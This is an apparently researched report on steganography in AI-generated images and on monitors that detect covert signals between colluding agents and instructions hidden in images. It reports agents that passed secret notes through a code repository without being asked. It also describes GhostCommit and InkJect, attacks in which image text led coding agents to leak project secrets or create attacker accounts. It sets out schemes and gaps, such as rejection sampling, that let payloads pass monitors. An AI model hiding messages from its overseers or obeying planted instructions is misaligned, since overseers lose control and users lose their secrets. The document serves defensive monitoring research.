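The first theorem is that a scheme is perfectly secure, meaning it leaves the distribution of images unchanged, if and only if it follows a coupling. A coupling is a table of probabilities for all payload-image pairs in which the row totals match the payload distribution and the column totals match the cover distribution. The pair probabilities of a perfectly secure scheme form such a table. Conversely, if a sender picks images according to a coupling, the column totals guarantee that the stego images have the cover distribution.

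The second theorem identifies the most efficient coupling. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. If *X* is the encrypted payload and *S* the image, the information that the image gives about the payload is

*I*(*X*; *S*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*S*) − *H*(*X*, *S*),

where *H*(*X*, *S*) is the entropy of the pair. The payload determines *H*(*X*), and perfect security forces *H*(*S*) to equal the entropy of ordinary images. The sender can only change the last term, so the best scheme is the coupling with the lowest joint entropy.

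In the example, *H*(*X*) is 1 and *H*(*S*) is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5. The joint entropy is also 1.5, so exactly one bit passes. Another coupling sends A or B for a 0 and A or C for a 1, with equal probability in each case. It is just as secure, but its joint entropy is 2, so only half a bit passes, because A appears half the time and the receiver cannot tell whether it means 0 or 1.

A perfectly secure scheme can send at most 1.5 bits per image on average with this model, because an image cannot carry more information than its entropy. A sender with a long payload can reach this limit by sending A when the next encrypted bit is 0, B when the next two are 10, and C when they are 11. Half of the images then carry one bit and half carry two, and the three images still appear with their usual frequencies. If a model always produced the same image for a prompt, the entropy would be zero and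 the image could carry no payload in this way.

### The image-model experiment

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for large cases, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' iMEC method applies one of these approximations repeatedly. A coupling that only approximates the minimum is still a coupling, so using one reduces capacity somewhat but does not reduce security.

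They tested it on Image Transformer, a model that builds a picture step by step and gives the probability of each possible next value. The colour pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and each payload was 80 random bits. The sender splits the payload into blocks and tracks what the receiver could infer about each one. At each step, the sender takes the block the receiver would be least certain about, couples it with the probabilities of the next value, and samples that value. The receiver repeats the same calculations and gradually becomes almost certain of every block.

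With iMEC, the estimated KL divergence between stego and cover images was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Across the tests, which also covered text and speech models, older methods generally had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. With 20-bit blocks, iMEC also fit more payload into the images than older methods did, but the coupling took about ten times as long as running the model. Using 10-bit blocks cut this to about a tenth of the model's running time but reduced the payload.

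These results compare stego images with the model's own output, so they do not show that anyone would mistake the tiny pictures for photographs. A monitor could also still ask why an agent was sending them. But where agents routinely exchange generated pictures, the model's output is the cover distribution, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical steganalysis may have little value there.

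Newer methods have removed some practical obstacles. In *SparSamp*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) combine the payload with pseudorandom numbers and use the result in place of the random numbers a model normally uses for sampling. This adds a small, constant amount of work at each step. They implemented it for text, image and audio models. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) presents a method for senders who cannot access the model's explicit probabilities.

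### Payloads in the starting noise of diffusion images

Hiding a payload is simpler with a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 16,384 random numbers, each drawn from the bell-shaped standard Gaussian distribution. Each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a sender can let the encrypted payload set the signs and choose the sizes at random as usual. The numbers still have exactly the Gaussian distribution, and the model processes them as usual, so the finished pictures have their usual distribution too.

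The receiver runs the model backwards to recover an approximation of the noise, then reads the signs. *Reject and Report* (2026) notes that anyone can do this inversion without a secret, using a substitute diffusion model. The monitor can therefore examine the noise too, but properly encrypted signs look like coin tosses.

An earlier scheme by Kim and colleagues produced realistic pictures but distorted the distribution of the starting noise. In *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) built an attack that inverts these pictures and detects the payloads with probability almost 1. They criticise the common practice of judging security by picture quality, because a monitor can examine more than the finished picture. Their own scheme leaves the noise distribution unchanged, and they prove that no efficient adversary can detect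 its payloads without the key.

*Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one sign per bit, for a total of 16,384 bits per picture. The paper shows that the KL divergence between its starting noise and ordinary noise is zero if the encrypted bits are independent coin tosses. Its experiments measured how accurately the receiver recovers the bits, but did not test whether a detector could spot the pictures. The receiver repeatedly adjusts its estimate until the model's decoder reproduces the received picture, and this recovered 98.5% of the bits from PNG files. The remaining 1.5% is about 240 wrong bits per picture, so a sender would have to use some of the capacity for error correction.

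#### An undetectable watermark

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a company recognise pictures from its own generator. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, designed one that nobody should be able to detect without the key. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) states that undetectability and steganographic secrecy are the same property, so two agents can use such a watermark as a hidden channel if it can carry a chosen message.

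The watermark sets the signs of the starting noise with a pseudorandom code, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The key contains a long list of secret parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the noise, three in most of the experiments, and the code arranges the signs so that the number of negative ones at those positions is usually even. A further secret string reverses some of the signs, and the key holder undoes this before checking. The code adds a few deliberate errors, and inversion adds more. If 7.4% of the recovered signs are wrong, a three-position check holds about 81% of the time in a watermarked picture and 50% of the time in any other. With nearly 16,000 checks, a key holder can easily tell the two apart. Anyone without the key would have to guess which three of the 16,384 positions belong together.

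The theorem is that if the underlying code is pseudorandom, no efficient algorithm can distinguish marked from unmarked pictures, even after requesting many of each. The code's pseudorandomness depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography that amounts to solving a system of equations in which some of the answers are wrong.

Gunn and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It eventually memorised the training pictures, but was right only 50% of the time on new ones. The same network learned to detect every other watermark they tested. Their watermark carried 512 bits robustly, and at least 2,500 bits when nobody altered the picture.

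Gaussian Shading, one of the watermarks that the network detected, also has a security proof, but the proof covers only a single picture. *SemBind* (2026) distinguishes this single-sample guarantee from one that holds across many pictures. In its basic form, Gaussian Shading uses the same pattern of signs in every picture. One picture doesn't reveal the watermark, because every pattern is equally likely. But two marked pictures agree in far more of their 16,384 signs than two ordinary pictures, which agree in about 8,192, give or take a few hundred. Gunn and colleagues show a set of marked pictures of a rose in which the flower is always in the same place. An agent that carelessly reused its key would also repeat a pattern across its pictures.

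#### The gap between the theorem and the settings

A network's failure to learn a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is undetectable. Gunn and colleagues warn that their settings do not meet the conditions of the security proof, and advise against using the watermark for steganography in its current form. A monitor can search for the parity checks by brute force. With three positions per check, this takes on the order of 16,384², or 270 million, steps. A rough calculation suggests that a hundred pictures made with one key would be enough, since a true check gives the same result in about 81 of them and very few false checks do. With seven positions per check, the search takes about 2⁸⁴ steps, too many for practically any monitor, but the watermark then survives less damage.

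Wang, Wang and colleagues present faster attacks in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025). One recovers some of the secret checks from the encoding key, which a sender needs to mark pictures. Another looks for identical rows in the encoding key, which make pairs of signs agree more often than they would by chance. They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion, with 128 keys and 16 pictures per key.

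| Attack | Positions per check | Keys on which it worked | Marked pictures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering secret checks | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Recovering secret checks | 4 | 78.9% | 66% | 4% |
| Identical rows | 3 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Identical rows | 4 | 2.3% | 100% | 0% |

The detection rates apply only to keys on which an attack worked. They are probably also for decisions based on all 16 pictures made with a key. At the weakest setting, the first attack recovered only about six checks per key, and applying six checks to a single picture would cause many false alarms.

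The attacker in these tests holds the encoding key. That is realistic for a public watermark, which anyone may be allowed to apply, but colluding agents would keep their key secret. The results don't give an ordinary monitor a working detector, but they show that a scheme with a valid security theorem can still be weak at the sizes people use. According to Wang and colleagues, a better way of generating keys almost eliminates the identical rows, but the starting noise of current image models is too short for this code to reach the usual 128-bit security standard.

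This weakness is specific to the pseudorandom code, which has to tolerate errors and let a key holder recognise a marked picture. A sender who encrypts a short payload with an ordinary cipher and writes it into the signs avoids the parity checks, though the payload may be harder for the receiver to recover.

### When an assumption fails

#### An exactly known cover distribution

In the example with three images, suppose the sender believes that the odds are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but innocent agents actually send A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The KL divergence per image is

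0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.02 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. From one image, the best detector has an average error of 45%, which is hardly better than guessing. Over 500 independent images, the divergence adds up to about 10 nats. The monitor can now simply count. An innocent agent sends about 300 copies of A and the colluding agent about 250, with a standard deviation of 11 in each case. If the monitor flags anyone who sends fewer than 275, both error rates are about 1%.

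Generated images come closer to meeting this assumption than photographs do. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues caution that normal content changes over time and depends on context, and that even good models approximate complex distributions imperfectly.

A colluding agent can also get the distribution of pictures wrong while using the right generator. Suppose innocent agents generate four pictures and send the best one, while the colluding agent sends the first picture that encodes its payload. Each of its pictures is an ordinary output of the model, but on average they are slightly worse than what the other agents send. A monitor who scores picture quality could notice this over hundreds of pictures. The monitor needs to know the innocent distribution better than the sender does to exploit such a mismatch, and an operator with complete records of many agents may well know it better.

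#### A shared key

The encrypted payload must look like random bits. For perfect security, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues encrypt the payload by combining it with a random key of the same length, so each payload bit uses up a bit of key. A shorter key with a standard cipher is more practical but gives only computational security.

Public keys can replace a shared secret. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper proved that two agents can even agree on a key through hidden messages. Perfect security is impossible without a shared secret, so this protection can only hold against detectors with limited computing power.

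An agent also has to keep its key somewhere, such as in its instructions, its stored notes, a file or the model's own weights. If the monitor finds the key, it can decode the pictures as the receiver does, and the proof no longer applies. Searching an agent's files for keys and for code that encodes payloads may therefore be more productive than examining the pictures. Keys that a model learned in training would be much harder to find.

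#### An intact channel

Damaging a picture can make its hidden message unreadable without making the message easier to detect. iMEC's receiver has to repeat the sender's calculations from the same pixel values, so even mild compression could disrupt decoding. The starting noise survives compression better. Li and colleagues recovered 97% of its signs from JPEG files at quality 90 and 88% at quality 50. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) demonstrates an attack that removes the pseudorandom-code watermark while largely preserving the picture, so an undetectable mark is not necessarily hard to remove.

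#### A monitor who sees only the image

Some of the proofs hold even when the monitor knows a great deal. Bauer and colleagues, for example, assume that the monitor has the diffusion model, its settings and the prompts. But they do not consider a monitor who judges senders by the subjects of their pictures or by their behaviour, or who controls the platform that carries the pictures. An operator of AI agents may have all of these advantages.

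The operator may also have access to the sender's random numbers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that only the sender knows the random source, and Bauer and colleagues assume that the adversary never sees the starting noise. Without that secrecy, perfect security can disappear entirely.

### Checking pictures by generating them again

Image generators usually compute the starting noise from a seed, a number that the user or the program supplies. Bauer and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's sampling process is deterministic given the noise and the prompt. An overseer who has the generator, its settings, the prompt and the seed can therefore regenerate the image and compare it with the one the agent sent. If the agent wrote a payload into the signs of the noise, or changed pixels afterwards, the two images will differ.

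Suppose the three-image model draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each picture, then produces A if *u* is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and C otherwise. An honest agent always sends the picture that *u* determines. The colluding agent chooses its picture to fit its payload, so the picture matches *u* only by chance, with a probability of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%. The chance that ten pictures all match is about 1 in 18,000, so a monitor that knows *u* for each picture would almost certainly detect the mismatch, although the pictures are perfectly secure against a monitor that doesn't.

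The difference follows from the second theorem's formula. Once the overseer knows the prompt and the seed, only one picture is possible, so the picture's entropy is zero and the random choices cannot carry a payload.

This works only if the agent cannot choose the seed. With rejection sampling, an agent tries many seeds and sends a picture whose keyed value matches the bits it wants to hide. The reported seed really does produce that picture, so it passes the check. The overseer therefore has to assign the seeds and record every picture generated, including those the agent discards. A thousand attempts for one picture would then stand out, but four would not, because people and agents often generate several pictures and pick the best. A free choice among four pictures can carry two bits. The operator could close this gap by allowing one attempt per prompt or by having a separate program choose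 the picture.

| What the overseer holds | What the overseer can find | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | Unusual pixel statistics | Payloads in the starting noise, rejection sampling |
| The generator and prompt as well | Distorted starting noise, a picture that does not fit its prompt | Schemes that keep the noise distribution, rejection sampling |
| A seed that the agent chose | Payloads in the noise, later changes to pixels | Rejection sampling |
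| A seed that the overseer assigned, and a record of all attempts | Repeated attempts as well | Choice of prompt, choice among a few pictures, timing |

Even an overseer who does not know the seed can detect some payloads if seeds are short. If every innocent picture comes from a 32-bit seed, there are only about 4.3 billion possible starting noises for each picture size. The entropy of a picture with a known prompt is then at most 32 bits, so no perfectly secure scheme can hide more than that in one picture. An agent that writes 512 payload bits into the noise almost certainly creates noise that no seed could produce. To check for this, the overseer could recover the noise from the picture and compare its signs with those from every possible seed. This search is feasible for 32-bit seeds, but longer seeds make it impossible.

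Regenerating a picture takes about as much computation as generating it the first time, so an operator may want to check only a sample. If the operator checks 10% of pictures at random, an agent that hides payloads in the noise of 20 pictures has about a 12% chance of escaping detection, while an agent that sends a single signal has a 90% chance.

Different hardware or software can also round numbers differently, so an image with no hidden payload may not exactly match the overseer's copy. If the overseer tolerates small differences, an agent can hide a payload in them by changing a few pixels. The overseer can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation on the same hardware and software, or by delivering its own copy of the image to the receiving agent.

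The same approach works for many charts, which an operator can redraw from the data and plotting code without a seed. It is less useful for screenshots of web pages that have since changed, and it cannot verify camera photographs, or pictures from another company's agents unless that company shares its records. It also does not restrict what an agent asks for, so an agent that writes its own prompts can still signal through the visible content of a picture.

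## Tests of monitors on images made or read by AI models

The security proofs do not protect hidden instructions from detection, because a monitor can test images on a copy of the receiving model. Suppose an image makes a model send an email 80% of the time, and the model almost never does this after seeing ordinary images. A monitor that flags any image that makes the copy try to send the email would miss this image 20% of the time and raise almost no false alarms. If stego images had the same distribution as cover images, ordinary images would trigger the email just as often.

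The monitor has to run the right model, give it roughly the prompt the user will give and detect unwanted responses. It also helps to examine the image in the form that reaches the language model. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, usually resizes a picture first. A vision encoder then converts it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content, and the language model works from these. A detector that works on the embeddings has only the information that can affect the answer, whereas pixel statistics also describe many details of the original file that never reach the language model.

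### Detectors that borrow from steganalysis

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image that make a neural network produce wrong outputs, and many hidden instructions take this form. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) built on an earlier remark that such images are "a sort of accidental steganography" and used steganalysis features to detect them.

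Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, applied the same idea to pictures that turn into a different picture when a program shrinks them. Their detector shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. It also compares the picture with a filtered copy and looks for unusual peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, a test taken from steganalysis. They set the thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. Given no information about how the pictures had been altered, the combined detector missed 0.3% of the altered pictures and falsely flagged 0.1% of the unaltered ones. However, each altered picture contained a whole second picture, a very large payload.

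Text that a model can read at only some image sizes seems harder to catch. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called ScaleGuard, which checks whether an image keeps the same meaning at several sizes. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the clean comparison images. Against attackers who had one round to adapt to the detector, it reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

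### Detectors inside the receiving model

In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared a detector that uses only the image file with one that uses the vision encoder. The test set had 25 ordinary images and 300 with hidden instructions, which changed things like the language or political slant of a model's answers. The file-based detector measured how much of an image consists of fine rather than coarse patterns and how evenly the patterns are spread. Its AUC was 0.87.

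The encoder-based detector covered random parts of the image in 50 different ways and measured how the embeddings changed. It then compared this change with the average for 32 known malicious images. The AUC was 0.92, rising to 0.95 with 64 known examples. Access to the encoder helped, but the file-based detector performed nearly as well. Zhong and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and 25 clean images are too few to measure a useful one, since a single false alarm would make the rate 4%.

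*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the model's answer depends on something unusual in the image. It lets the model answer as usual, then finds the directions in which the model's internal representation of the image differs most from that of clean images. It removes those directions and recalculates the probability of the same answer. Suppose one word of the answer had a probability of 0.9. If the word came from a hidden instruction, its probability might fall to 0.01, a drop of 4.5 in the natural logarithm. In an honest answer, it might fall only to 0.7, a drop of 0.25. AVERT averages the three largest drops.

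AVERT also checks how probable the same answer would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France. A normal answer to a question about a picture becomes very unlikely, while an answer an attacker has forced often stays likely. AVERT flags an answer if either score passes its threshold.

On the development data, AVERT flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers. The second figure largely reflects the thresholds, which Nguyen and colleagues set to flag about 5% of clean answers. With that limit lowered to 0.25%, AVERT stopped only 78.6% of attacks in a test on one model. A false alarm does little harm because the model answers again without the suspicious directions, and the four models tested kept at least 96% of their usual performance on average. If a person reviewed each flag instead, they would have to check about 5,200 false alarms for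 every 100,000 clean images.

Attackers who knew how AVERT worked succeeded more often. Nguyen and colleagues made images whose instructions were designed to survive the removal step, and 23% to 26% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 75% to 84% without AVERT. They also made images designed to avoid being flagged. Most of these failed even without AVERT, which suggests that an instruction strong enough to control the answer is hard to disguise. But among 48 images that each targeted one question, eight worked without AVERT and seven still worked with it.

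Other detectors use different signals from the model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how an image relates to a set of general descriptions and how stable these relations are when the image changes slightly, in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector did well on attacks it was trained on and somewhat less well on new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector that splits the model's internal activity into many separate features and looks for those associated with attacks. The paper reports strong results, including on unfamiliar images and attacks.

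### Instructions on web pages

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 2,022 malicious and 948 benign images from web pages. Some attacks put instructions into the visible page, for example in a pop-up or a forum post. Others, including WebInject, changed pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The table gives results for screenshots.

| Detector | Visible instructions caught | WebInject images caught | Benign screenshots flagged |
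|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked whether the image is malicious | 75–94% | 0% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked the same | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained further as a detector | 11–58% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Classifier using embeddings from a vision encoder | 0–14% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| JailGuard, which compares a model's responses to altered copies | 4–8% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| All five, flagging an image if any one does | 84–100% | 12.8% | 16.8% |

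GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was useful against visible instructions and raised few false alarms. None of the detectors worked well against WebInject. JailGuard flagged WebInject images about as often as benign screenshots, and the combination flagged benign screenshots more often than WebInject images. Access to a vision encoder is therefore not enough to detect WebInject. The embedding classifier was trained on ordinary photographs and other kinds of attack, and it used a different encoder from the one WebInject targeted.

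The false alarms add up quickly as an agent works. If errors are independent, an agent that takes ten screenshots of harmless pages has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm from the combined detectors, but only about a 3% chance from GPT-4o alone. Training the embedding classifier on web attacks often improved detection of the attack used for training, but the classifier then either did poorly on other attacks or flagged many more benign screenshots, up to 20% of them.

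Checking the caption a model writes for an image can work better than checking the image. One attack in the benchmark alters product pictures so that a captioning model writes a misleading description for the agent. Of 298 altered pictures, 94 led to captions that contained an explicit instruction. A text detector based on GPT-4o caught 40% of those captions and flagged none of 226 ordinary ones. It caught none of the other 204 captions, which misled the agent but contained no instruction. When GPT-4o inspected the 298 pictures directly, it caught 3%.

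### Vision-language models as steganalysts

*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) trained language models to detect hidden messages in text and found that the few likely to escape detection were short and fluently worded. The nearest equivalent for images tests whether vision-language models can find hidden instructions, which is easier than finding an arbitrary payload.

In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) gave three vision-language models a few examples and told them to examine an image's texture separately from its meaning. The prompt described the kind of noise to look for and the flat, clean colours that real websites usually have. The models inspected 500 WebInject images and 500 benign ones.

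| Model | WebInject images caught, specialised prompt | WebInject images caught, general prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 99.8% | 66.2% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 83.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 67.0% | 10.2% |

With the specialised prompt, none of the models flagged a benign image. However, almost all of the benign images were pictures of yoga poses, while the attacked ones were screenshots of web pages, so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging every screenshot and passing every yoga picture. The result is therefore weak evidence that these models do much better than GPT-4o did in WAInjectBench. It also does not show how often they would flag a benign web page, which is the false-alarm rate an operator of web agents needs.

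The effect of the prompt is more informative because all the images in that comparison were WebInject screenshots. Telling the models what to look for made them flag more of these screenshots, though it may also make them flag more clean ones. Li and Li also ran a simple pixel-noise detector with fixed thresholds, which flagged every image, both attacked and benign.

These results are little evidence of how well monitors would detect payloads hidden with methods like S-UNIWARD. WebInject has to alter a screenshot enough to control a model's actions, while an ordinary hidden payload only needs to be readable by a program with the key. Like object classifiers, vision encoders mainly learn to represent what a picture shows, so they may discard the traces that a steganalysis network uses to detect a payload.

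### Coordination signals

A monitor that uses the receiving model's encoder loses that advantage when the payload is a coordination signal. The receiving agent may decode the signal with a program, in which case the payload doesn't have to pass through the vision encoder. Even if the model reads the signal directly, a copy of the model without the agreed code or key is unlikely to respond to it.

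*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, 2026, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML) reported that detection ranged from near chance for monitors that saw only pixels to near perfect for those that could compare against a reference. An operator who regenerates images from recorded seeds has such a reference.

A reference helps little, however, if the message is in the visible content. When an agent writes the code for a drawing, running the code again reproduces any message in the drawing. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.1 hid a message in each of 50 pictures on request. A fresh instance of the model, told to look for hidden messages, could read the messages in 39 of them (78%).

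A message conveyed by what an image depicts leaves pixel statistics untouched, so the monitor has to interpret the image and identify which features the task required. In a bar chart, for example, the data determine the height of each bar, but its colour may be a free choice. Almost everything in an illustration of a landscape is a free choice, so an unusual arrangement is only weak evidence of a message.

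Longer messages are easier to confirm once a monitor finds the right way to read them. Suppose a monitor tries a million ways of turning a picture's features into letters or bits. A meaningful sentence of 40 letters would almost never appear by chance. But about a thousand of those readings would produce any given ten-bit signal by chance, and the monitor usually would not know which ten bits to look for. Success at reading long plain-language messages is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect short signals. If the sender encrypts the payload, even the correct reading looks random.

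### Watching a population of agents

A monitor can also look for the effects of a signal on behaviour. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for agents from different organisations that work on shared infrastructure. Some of them might secretly agree on who should win an auction, for example. The monitor cannot inspect the models, and may see only some of the agents. It observes their messages, tool calls and timing, and combines five kinds of evidence:

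- whether an agent's output predicts outcomes, such as who wins, across repeated runs
- whether the relation between agents and outcomes disappears when the monitor shuffles the agents' identities
- whether the wording differs from what is normal in that context
- whether the intervals between messages or the rate of actions show a pattern
- whether the order and contents of tool calls are unusual

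A trained classifier turns this evidence into one score. To set the threshold, the monitor runs agents that are not colluding and scores these control runs. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it uses a threshold that only 1% of the control runs exceed. Ghanem also plans for a rate of 0.1%, which requires about a thousand control runs to set reliably. The method works only if the control runs resemble later innocent runs. If the agents' software or tasks change, the false-alarm rate can rise, much as it does when an image detector is used on images from a new source.

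The planned experiment tests the detector against agents that keep changing their code to lower its score. The paper gives detection rates for this experiment, but labels them all as illustrative placeholders for future measurements. It therefore provides no evidence of how many colluding groups the detector would catch, and its false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% are targets that no experiment has confirmed.

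The theoretical part, which does not depend on those placeholders, applies the KL-divergence limit on image detectors to the behaviour of agents. If collusion shifts the observed behaviour by 0.005 nats per decision, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most 5.1% of cases from one decision. If the monitor has access to only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent, the limit falls to 2.6%. Evidence accumulates across decisions, as in pooled steganalysis, so the limit rises to about 50% with full visibility and 100 independent decisions.

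The proposed scenarios cover bidding, reviewing and checking code, and none involves images. The detector works on text and records of actions. A monitor could apply it to images by first describing each picture by features such as colours, layout and subject.

Suppose one agent sends charts with blue or orange bars equally often, and another makes high or low bids equally often. If the colours and bids are unrelated, a rule such as "blue means high" should be right in about 50 of 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5. If it is right in 80, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even if the monitor has tried a thousand other features. The pattern may still have an innocent cause, such as a house style that uses blue for urgent contracts, which control runs can reveal. If the agents use the signal only once, there is no pattern to find.

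### Signals sent on request and unasked

Laboratory tests mostly use deliberately hidden messages. In the reported test, researchers told Claude Fable 5.1 to hide messages, so the result shows that the model can do so, but not how often it would without being told. Every picture in the test contained a message, so the test also cannot give a false-alarm rate.

*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that coordinated without being asked to. They used files and directory names, not images, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident confirms that they communicated through a software repository.

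Ghanem warns that collusion may be easier to detect when agents are instructed to collude than when it emerges from their incentives. One possible reason is that an instructed agent has the plan in its prompt and may discuss it while working, whereas a convention that develops during training may never appear in writing. A monitor tested only on instructed agents could therefore seem more reliable than it would be against agents that began signalling without being told to. Ghanem recommends testing at least one case in which collusion emerges from the rewards.

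## What has been observed in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, malware provides the longest record of hidden payloads in images. Criminals and spies have used images to send code and commands to infected computers and to carry stolen data out of them. Cases involving AI agents are more recent, and most of the attacks among them are demonstrations by researchers.

### Malware that hides data in pictures

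Duqu, malware that spied on industrial manufacturers in 2011, put stolen data into JPEG files before sending it out. A 2014 version of Zeus, which steals from bank accounts, kept its settings in a JPEG, and Stegoloader hid program code in PNG files in 2015. Sun and colleagues describe malware that reads its commands from memes on Twitter, and espionage campaigns that store payloads in harmless-looking images on cloud services. To a network monitoring tool, an infected computer fetching such an image looks like a person viewing a picture.

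Analysts have usually found these payloads by starting from the malware rather than the image. In these attacks, a program on the infected computer has to extract the payload, and it typically contains the key. An analyst with a copy of the program can run it in an isolated environment, see which images it opens and decode them the same way. With Zeus, analysts noticed the malware downloading a picture, found the same picture elsewhere on the web and compared the two files. The malware's copy had extra data attached after the end of the image. A simple check of the file's structure would find this data, but pixel statistics would miss it because the pixels were unchanged.

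These cases provide little evidence of how well steganalysis works in the field, because analysts know only about the payloads that left some other clue and can't count the rest. Researchers also mostly test detectors on stego images they made themselves, not on images from real malware, so benchmark error rates may not apply.

UNCOVER, a European project that built steganalysis tools for police and forensic institutes between 2021 and 2024, found that detection improved when investigators had partial information about the original image, such as a small preview. An operator of AI agents can do better by saving every image when a tool first produces it and comparing it, pixel by pixel, with any later copy that should be identical.

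The malware cases also suggest looking for the program that decodes the payload. If an agent runs such a program to read a coordination signal, it may appear in the agent's tool-call log. A hidden instruction leaves no such trace, because a vision-language model can read it directly from the image.

### Instructions planted for coding agents

In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City demonstrated GhostCommit, an attack on AI coding assistants. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the attack begins with a pull request, a proposed change to a shared software project that people or AI tools are supposed to review before it is accepted. The researchers' pull request included an image containing written instructions, along with a harmless-looking text file that referred to the image. Later, when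 a developer gave a coding agent an unrelated task, the agent opened the image, followed the instructions and copied the project's passwords and other secrets into the code in disguised form.

Two AI review tools, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, raised no alarm when the Ghostcommit attack hid its instruction in an image. Both did immediately flag the same kind of instruction when it appeared as plain text, according to *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, an article from Cyber Security News. CodeRabbit skips images by default, Antipov (2026) reports in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* for the Russian news site SecurityLab. Even a picture that contained the words "malicious prompt injection" and openly demanded the secrets produced no warning.

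Anyone who opened the picture used in GhostCommit could have read the instructions in it. The attack relied on nobody doing so, and therefore needed no steganography in the pixels. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, secret scanners, which search code for passwords, missed the theft at the last step because they do not decode disguised data.

The ASSET researchers examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 active open-source projects and found that 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantive review from a person or a tool. In projects that don't review changes carefully, an image detector would make little difference unless it ran automatically on every change.

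Whether the attack worked depended more on the coding tool than on the model inside it. Antipov reports that the widely used coding tools Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, refused with every model the researchers tried. The same Claude Sonnet model followed the instructions in the image in Cursor but refused in Claude Code. Malwarebytes attributes the difference to the software around the model, which determines what files to load, which project rules to trust and what limits to apply.

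A monitor that tests suspicious images on a copy of the receiving model has to copy the surrounding software too. If it showed the GhostCommit image to Sonnet in Claude Code, it would get a refusal and might then pass the image to an agent that runs Sonnet in Cursor. The monitor also has to check what the agent does while it works. In one test, Claude Opus wrote down the secrets, then recognised the trick and deleted them, so a check of only the finished code would have found nothing wrong.

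The researchers also built a reviewer that reads images as well as text and code, and tested it on 80 new pull requests, 30 of them harmless. It caught every attack that used an image, missed one other attack and raised no false alarms. With only 30 harmless examples, however, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. At that rate, a project that receives 200 pull requests a month could get about 20 false alarms.

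### Text that filters cannot read

InkJect, an attack that the AI security company DeepKeep also presented in July 2026, uses text that is likely to be missed by an ordinary filter or by a person who opens the image. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, describes a user who asks an agent to set up a website from public code. An image among the files contains instructions for the agent to create an extra administrator account with login details that the attacker knows. The website works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

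Many filters run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, and then search the result for suspicious instructions. If OCR finds no text, the filter lets the image through. InkJect exploits this by using lettering that vision-language models can read but OCR cannot. One version uses text with so little contrast that the picture looks blank to a person, and the other distorts the lettering too much for OCR to read. IT-Online reports that protections against malicious text did not extend to the models' image inputs.

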